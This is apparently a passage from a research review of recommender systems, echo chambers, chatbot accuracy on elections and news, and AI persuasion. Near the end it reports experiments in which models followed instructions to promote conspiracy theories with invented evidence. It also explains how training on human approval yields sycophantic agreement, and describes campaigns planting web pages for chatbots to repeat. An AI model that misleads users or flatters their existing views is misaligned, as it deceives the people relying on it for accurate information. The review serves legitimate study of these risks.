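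Theoretical work supports adding random exploration to recommendations to counter feedback loops. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, describes using a controlled amount of informed randomness to break them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) concludes that a perfectly accurate model often narrows a feed quickly, and that continuous random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items work best against this.

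Changes in a user's interests limit feedback loops less reliably. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, show that random fluctuations in interests do not prevent a loop, but that some chance of interests resetting completely limits it. Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender systems issue polarization in social networks*, simulated users who like novelty. Personalised recommendations still raised polarization slightly, and the taste for novelty did not significantly reduce it.

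In the first two rows of the table, the man's tastes never change. In the first row, his feed fills almost entirely with angry videos, yet he is no more drawn to an angry video on day 21 than he was on day 1. The recommender would create demand only if watching these videos made him more likely to click on the next one or to look for more elsewhere. Researchers cannot tell whether this happened from a record of what he watched.

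### YouTube before 2019

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for signs that viewers move toward extremism. They collected more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirt with white supremacist ideas but reject the label, and "Alt-right" channels promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers used ordinary media channels for comparison.

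About 1.25 million people commented only on the two milder groups of channels in 2017. Of those the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 12% went on to comment on an Alt-right video, most of them only once or twice. About 5% of people who had commented only on media channels did the same. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder political channels. The researchers checked 900 of the comments by hand and found only five that could count as criticism of the videos.

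So people did move in the direction that the rabbit hole theory predicts, but their comments don't show how they got there. They might have followed a recommendation, a link from another website, or a guest on a favourite podcast to the guest's own channel. To examine the recommender, Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who follows them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 tries, compared with about once in 2,000 with video recommendations. The recommendations were not personalised, and they came after the period that the comments cover. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that they cannot determine the algorithm's role.

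In 2019 YouTube announced changes to reduce the spread of videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later said that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations had halved. Ribeiro's comments and Tufekci's article concern the platform before these changes, but the main studies since then examined it afterwards. An exception is a study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues of Americans' browsing between 2016 and 2019, which found that people often reached far-right videos through links on other sites. This suggests that recommendations were not the only route to such videos, but researchers can no longer run experiments on the old algorithm.

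### YouTube after 2019

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube, and what the site recommended to them, from July to December 2020. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels, a concentration similar to that of untrustworthy sources on Twitter. About 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one such channel.

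Many of these viewers already held hostile views. Some participants had answered questions about sexism in a 2018 survey, and Chen and colleagues used the answers to predict viewing time on "alternative" channels, a milder category than the extremist ones. They predicted 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest hostile sexism scores and 383 minutes for those with the highest, though the plausible range for the second figure was 76 to 1,933 minutes.

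YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos beside ordinary ones. But when someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. Among people who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel, 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. In a country with some 250 million YouTube users, even 3% is several million people, though watching one video is far from adopting its views.

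Viewing in 2020 could not have caused the attitudes measured in 2018, but viewing before 2018 could have. Subscriptions may also have begun with a recommendation. On X, people new to the ranked feed started following activists whose posts it had shown them. A researcher who looked later would have seen only that they had chosen to follow those accounts.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate choice from recommendation. Ribeiro is one of the co-authors. They took real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, and replayed them with automated accounts:

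1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
2. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually chosen.
3. The other three relied on recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person's viewing. The gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content, and the recommendation-following bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although they lingered on the homepage.

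An earlier audit, Haroon and colleagues' *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), found a slight drift toward the extremes. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), recommendations to very left-wing bots moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and those to very right-wing bots from 0.77 to 0.79. These changes are too small to fit Tufekci's description.

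The result from the replayed histories is strong evidence that the recommender does not push people to extremes against their inclinations. It is weaker evidence that recommendations do no harm, because people do not choose videos at random. Suppose three of ten recommended videos are far-right, and a viewer always picks one of those three. A bot choosing at random would watch 30% far-right videos and seem moderate by comparison, even though recommendations supplied everything the viewer watched.

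### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether watching recommended videos changes people's views. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using a copy of YouTube's interface filled with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four recommendations matched the slant of the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group. In all, the researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations.

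The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, about the difference random clicking would produce. In every group of liberals and conservatives, people also favoured their own side by four or five points. On an opinion index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only clear shifts came in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and some moderates by 0.05. A shift of 0.03 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving one step on every question.

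The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole hypothesis directly by assigning people fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect. Moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but nobody checked whether what they learned was true. The sequence they saw made no detectable difference to how much they said they had learned.

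Sessions averaged only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues reply that the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments found effects. This is a fair answer to the objection that short sessions can't change minds, but it doesn't rule out effects that build up over years. The recommendations also didn't account for each person's history. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, finds the same weakness in most of the studies it covers.

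Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say algorithms polarize people, and they are right about the typical viewer. The slanted recommendations in their study were more one-sided than YouTube's own, so the result is also somewhat informative about the platform before 2019.

### TikTok, where users choose less

On YouTube, people can search, subscribe and pick from a list. TikTok's For You feed plays one video after another, and users mostly watch or skip, so recommendations can do more to shape what they watch. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 323 week-long tests with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos supporting one party and then watched whatever TikTok played.

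Accounts that began with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than those that began with Democratic videos. The accounts that began with Democratic videos saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, views and other visible measures of popularity did not explain the gap.

The feeds also became more one-sided over the 27 weeks of the study. But the researchers started new accounts every week, so this reflects changes on TikTok or in the campaign, not individual feeds becoming more one-sided over time. Within each week, political videos surged after the initial viewing and then declined, whereas a rabbit hole would make them increasingly common. They still appeared more often than in accounts with no political history.

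Other audits of TikTok disagree about the direction of the slant. Earlier studies had found a push to the right. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts controlled by language models and found that feeds shifted rapidly toward popular, safe topics. On US politics, they drifted toward the side the account did not favour.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the bots behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), bots that passively watched partisan videos did not receive a meaningfully partisan feed, so the researchers had to make them search as well. Bots that only watch also send no likes or follows, which did most to personalise TikTok feeds in a study cited by *AutoLike* (2025).

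Bots can also exaggerate what real users experience. Few people would begin on TikTok by watching 400 videos praising one party, and bots keep watching when a person would get bored or stop. A week-old account also can't show what happens after years of use. The choice of starting videos can introduce bias too. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, eight of the twelve Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, and TikTok may treat the two audiences differently. Real users reported a similar imbalance in the researchers' survey of 1,008 people, but the sample was not representative. None of these audits can show whether the videos persuade anyone, because bots have no beliefs to change.

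### Why reviews of echo chambers disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers on social media and found that 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 offered little or no support. A study's method largely predicts its result. Studies that map who interacts with whom usually find echo chambers, while surveys of everything people read and watch usually don't.

Whether someone appears to be in an echo chamber can depend on what researchers measure. A woman who reposts only fellow conservatives but also watches network news and reads a local paper that endorses Democrats would appear to be in one if researchers mapped her reposts, but not if they surveyed her media use. Even on one platform, the result can depend on which network they examine. One study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter found separate camps in the links between their accounts but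 not in their retweets.

Maps of interactions over-represent very active users, and survey respondents may exaggerate how many different viewpoints they see. Most of the supporting studies also used American data, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a divided society may produce divided networks, rather than the reverse. The count of 76 to 26 is therefore a poor guide to how many people are in echo chambers. For public knowledge, the whole range of what a person reads and watches matters more than whom they repost. But both methods could miss Nguyen's kind of echo chamber, since its members may see plenty of outside news and believe none of it. Hardly any of the 129 studies measured such distrust.

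### The average viewer and the few already inclined

Browsing records, replayed histories and experiments on opinion all suggest that since 2019, YouTube's recommendations have mostly followed the average viewer's demand. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly convincing. The earlier migration Ribeiro and colleagues found is real, but nobody recorded the personalised recommendations those viewers received at the time, so whether the older recommender created demand is unresolved.

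Much less is known about people already inclined to extreme views. If recommendations moved one viewer in 200 halfway across Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would shift by 0.0025, an eighth of the smallest effect that their experiments could reliably detect. Yet one in 200 of 250 million American users would be 1.25 million people. The replayed histories suggest that YouTube is unlikely to push such viewers further than they already want to go, but they don't show what would happen to those viewers' beliefs if the recommendations stopped.

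Recommendations could also affect this group without converting anyone. They alert subscribers to new videos and help extremist channels keep an audience, and Chen and colleagues point out that the channels continue to profit from that audience. Removing those recommendations might reduce how much extreme material the viewers watch and how much money its makers earn, without changing the viewers' opinions.

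## Whether AI answers are more accurate than the sources they replace

Williams's case for chatbots depends on their accuracy, but so far few people get much of their news from them. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, 10% of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, though Press Gazette reports that use did not rise in the UK or the US. Only 1% called AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

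The heaviest news consumers were more likely to use chatbots for news (18%) than people who get news once a day (7%). Users most often asked a follow-up question (42%), which suggests that many of them use chatbots alongside other news sources.

Surveys disagree about how many Americans use AI for election information. A Pew poll in October 2026 found that 8% of US voters had used a chatbot for this purpose, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had looked up election information with AI. The gap may be partly because the second survey apparently asked about AI of any kind, which many people encounter without choosing to.

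Google places AI Overviews above its ordinary search results. A version of its Gemini model writes these summaries from web pages. They reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews. In the US, 60% of adults say they read AI summaries in search results. Google shows AI Overviews less often for politics. In spring 2026, they appeared for 7.5% of trending political searches, compared with 13.7% of all trending searches and 65% of trending searches phrased as questions.

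### Why published error rates range from 0% to 90%

Four groups tested chatbots on the 2026 US elections. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions for *AI and Elections* (2026). Schaul and Duncan, of *The Washington Post*, asked six chatbots for voter guides, using an address in every US county. Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots on voting logistics, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

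| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | A claim that official state websites contradict | 0% |
| Dewey Square Group, October | Wrong or outdated voting information | 13.9% |
| *Washington Post*, October | Wrong congressional district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |
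| Forum AI, same answers | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The last two rows describe the same answers. Forum AI marked down most of the 90% for slant or poor sources without finding a factual error. In a large 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists similarly found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers about the news, but major inaccuracies in only 20%. The lower figures are a better guide to how often a reader would come away believing something false, though poor sourcing is still a fault.

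A chatbot can also avoid errors by leaving information out. In the *Post*'s test, 48% of the voter guides named no congressional district at all. Wilkins misreads this as "a nearly 48-percent error rate". The 22% applies only to the other 52% of guides, so about 11% of all guides gave the wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often because they usually left the district out.

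The 0% in the table has a similar weakness. During States United's test, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT wrote full answers with no detectable errors, but 89% of its lists of candidates for governor were missing at least one candidate. The test also covered only three states. Still, it suggests some progress, since 7–8% of answers to a simpler round of questions a few months earlier contained errors.

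The choice of questions matters at least as much. Hundreds of web pages explain how to register to vote in Michigan, but few list the district for a particular house in rural Georgia. Other auditors ask about falsehoods already in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). That is a useful test of resistance to propaganda, but its results would greatly overstate the error rate on everyday questions.

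Even the ranking of chatbots depends on the questions they are asked. Claude did best in NewsGuard's 2025 test, repeating 10% of the false claims, as the news site Mezha reported, but worst in Dewey Square's test, where a third of its answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two versions and found similar answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

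Web search also changes the results. A chatbot needs it to pick up recent changes, such as a deadline that officials moved last month, but may then repeat errors from the pages it finds. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers can also differ between users. An audit using fresh accounts may therefore miss what a regular user sees.

Most of these tests identify the product but not the model behind it, which makes progress hard to measure. In one exception, the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* by putting the same 4,326 short factual questions to Google twice. The overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 in October 2025 and 91% with Gemini 3 in February 2026, according to the technology site The Decoder, so the share of wrong answers fell by two-fifths.

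The largest audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), tested whether the cited sources support an answer. It split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. At least one unsupported claim appeared in 58% of the overviews.

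An unsupported claim may still be true. Xu and colleagues did not check social media pages, and if those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. In Oumi's test, the share of *correct* answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, even as accuracy improved. States United quotes those two figures as "error rates", although they cover only correct answers.

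### What readers would otherwise have seen

An error rate for AI answers means little without one for the sources they replace, which most audits don't measure. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is an exception. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had recently spread and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, the second question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. The researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

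Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots debunked the propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the stories at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). On 18 of 120 search pages (15%), the only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

The scoring was lenient to both chatbots and search engines. A search page passed if a single relevant link was sound, even if the reader would have clicked on another. The chatbots' 7% failure rate excluded answers that repeated the story and then raised a doubt further down. Nearly a fifth of answers fell into this category between debunking and outright failure. One of the four search engines was the Russian engine Yandex. If it accounted for ten of the 18 search failures, the other three would have failed on 9% of pages, close to the chatbots' 7%.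 The test therefore shows that chatbots with web access can match a page of search results on this kind of question, and probably beat it, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them, although overall they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful links.

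Xu and colleagues compared the credibility of sources, not the accuracy of answers. They scored websites from 0 to 1 using a measure that combines several expert and public credibility ratings. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results, where half the links led to social media, forums or video sites. But people pay most attention to the top of the page, and when they compared the overview's sources with only the first link, the link scored higher, at 0.78 to 0.74. The overview therefore gives someone who would have read the top result slightly less credible sources and some risk of a bad summary, but it is probably an improvement for someone who would have clicked on a Facebook post halfway down.

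AI answers with the same error rate can therefore help one group and harm another. Suppose a chatbot gives the right deadline for registering to vote 90% of the time. The table shows three groups of 1,000 people, using invented figures for what they would have believed without the chatbot.

| What they would have done without the chatbot | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on friends' posts | 250 | 100 |
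| Checked the state's election website | 10 | 100 |
| Not looked it up | 0 (nobody knows the deadline) | 100 (the other 900 know it) |

The chatbot removes 150 errors from the first group and adds 90 to the second. If everyone belonged to one of these two groups, it would reduce total errors as long as fewer than 62.5% of its users would otherwise have checked the official site. The third group gains most, since 900 people learn the deadline. A survey that counted only false beliefs would miss this gain and count only the 100 people the chatbot misinformed.

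The Reuters Institute's figures suggest that people who use chatbots for news today have good alternatives, because so many of them follow the news closely. AI Overviews reach a much broader group, including people who would otherwise have read only a headline. Chatbots could also protect people in this broader group by sending them to the official site. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39% of its answers to States United's questions.

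None of these audits compares AI answers with social media feeds, the alternative that matters most for Williams's argument. That comparison would be difficult because people ask a chatbot a question, while a feed shows them things they did not ask about.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Chatbot errors can be hard to spot because a chatbot states a wrong date as smoothly as a right one, whereas a careless website often has an unfamiliar name, a clumsy design or an angry tone. When NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and that Russian state media had helped to spread. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official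 confirmation.

The voter guides had the same problem. Most of them warned that they might contain errors or directed voters to official tools, but often below a long and partly wrong list of races. Some errors could keep people from voting. In Dewey Square's test, 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

Readers could catch some of these errors by opening the sources. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 9% of respondents said they use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. If people report their habits accurately, somewhat less than half of chatbot news users always or often click through. Among people who click through, chatbot users are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news.

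Readers probably scrutinise AI Overviews less. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Readers who do open the links may find nothing about the claim. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who commented on the NPR test, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, and says the second answer is usually better. This takes less effort than opening eight links, but the reader is still relying on the same model.

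### Planting pages for chatbots to find

Anyone who wants to influence AI answers can publish pages for the models to find. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to questions about them. The practice still sometimes works. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that Gemini and other models had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including as a source for a claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

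NPR's results are more reassuring. Chatbots failed outright to challenge the falsehood in only 7% of questions about recent foreign falsehoods, and AI answers mostly cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The 7% isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because the questions and scoring differed, but it suggests that publishing in bulk is not enough to control chatbots' answers, at least in English. Researchers reported in *Nature* that models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese, apparently because the state controls so much of what appears in that language.

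Planted pages are most likely to mislead AI models when few other pages cover the same subject. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. Fact-checks probably explain some of the difference, though fact-checkers also choose prominent stories, which other reliable outlets are likely to cover. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

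Local politics is an easier target than a war that every major newspaper covers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a NewsGuard audit of 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news. NewsGuard asked seven AI tools about candidates and issues these sites had covered, and 48% of the answers cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer in 168 mentioned that the source was partisan. The share of answers citing these sites would be lower for political questions in general, since NewsGuard chose subjects they had covered, and a partisan article can be accurate. But readers couldn't tell from the answer that a campaign's allies might have written part of it.

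A single web page can change a chatbot's answer. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The owner, who described himself to the *Post* as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him, and corrected the page. His error was accidental, but Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to repeat. There may be only two or three web pages about a race for county clerk, so a campaign that adds one more could supply much of the answer.

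## Whether talking to AI moves people toward the truth

An accurate answer improves public knowledge only if readers believe it. Optimists and critics agree that conversations with AI can change people's minds, but disagree about the direction. In experiments, these conversations have moved people toward the truth, toward whatever researchers told the model to argue, and further toward views they already held.

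### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known evidence that talking to AI can move people toward the truth comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person with evidence against the theory, while others talked to the AI about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

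*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026. The corrected analysis, of 2,044 believers, still shows a reduction of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who worked on several of the studies behind the limited-effects view, says that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

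Later work suggests that the evidence itself changes people's minds. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight kinds of conversation with GPT-4. Debunking worked when participants knew the AI wanted to change their minds, when they treated the conversation as a debate, and when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that debunking also works when people think the AI is human, so it doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

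Talking to AI can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied 789 Americans recruited within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Conversations with AI reduced such beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with discussing something else or reading a fact sheet.

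In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to correct people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after. On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

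The researchers conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, but their data don't rule out a difference. They estimate the benefit of researching a topic at 0.26 and the chatbots' advantage over search at 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible. Showing that two methods are equivalent normally requires the whole margin of error to fall inside that range, but here it extends past both ends. The evidence that chatbots left people better informed than doing no research is much stronger.

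### Arguing for whatever the operator wants

When people start with a false belief and the AI argues against it, any successful persuasion brings them closer to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth itself gives AI an advantage. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had AI argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false.

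GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it debunked one. The standard version of GPT-4o was nearly as effective in both directions. Participants also rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. Promotion had less effect partly because the model, under this instruction, sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

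The researchers then tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results of telling each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

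GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. The other three models followed their instructions. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, but it changed beliefs at least as much, which suggests that a model can mislead people without making false claims very often. Even the most accurate GPT-4o conversations promoting the theory raised belief in it, because selected facts can mislead people, much as the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate vaccine story could.

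The truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more very large changes of mind than promotion did. A second conversation correcting the AI's falsehoods brought belief below its starting point, although a correction would rarely come so immediately outside an experiment. The researchers also asked participants to write social media posts about their theory. After debunking, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with any model, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe.

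*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what makes AI persuasive. In it, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. That counts against Ferrara's worry about tailored propaganda, at least for conversations about policy.

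Settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when the researchers told it to focus on information, and 78% of the time with other instructions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, then used that reply. This made openly available models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, but 30% of the claims made would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average setting.

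The falsehoods themselves don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A model trying to make as many factual claims as possible probably runs out of accurate ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

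The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These results limit Mercier's theory that people filter out bad information by judging the arguments. People may judge well whether a fact would support a conclusion, but the average unrestricted AI conversation contained 37 claims and lasted 14 minutes, which is too little time to check them all.

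AI can also change opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved potential voters toward the candidate they liked less. The effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

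Instructing models to be truthful did not eliminate inaccuracies. According to an accompanying commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), AI can still spread "uneven inaccuracies" because models' knowledge varies by subject. A campaign that asks a model to make its case could therefore mislead voters unintentionally.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it, because companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to train a second model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The company then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score well. If people like hearing that they are right, answers that agree with them will score higher.

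Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In the standard model of such ratings, that gives the agreeable answer a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In theory, full training then changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score advantage / β)

Here β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally agreed half the time, training on raters' slight preference for agreement makes it agree 88% of the time.

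A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains. A user might be trying to work out a hidden rule about number sequences. She guesses that each number is two more than the last, but the real rule allows any increasing numbers. The chatbot gives her 2-4-6, 10-12-14 and 21-23-25. All three sequences follow the real rule, but they also fit her guess, so they don't show her that it is wrong.

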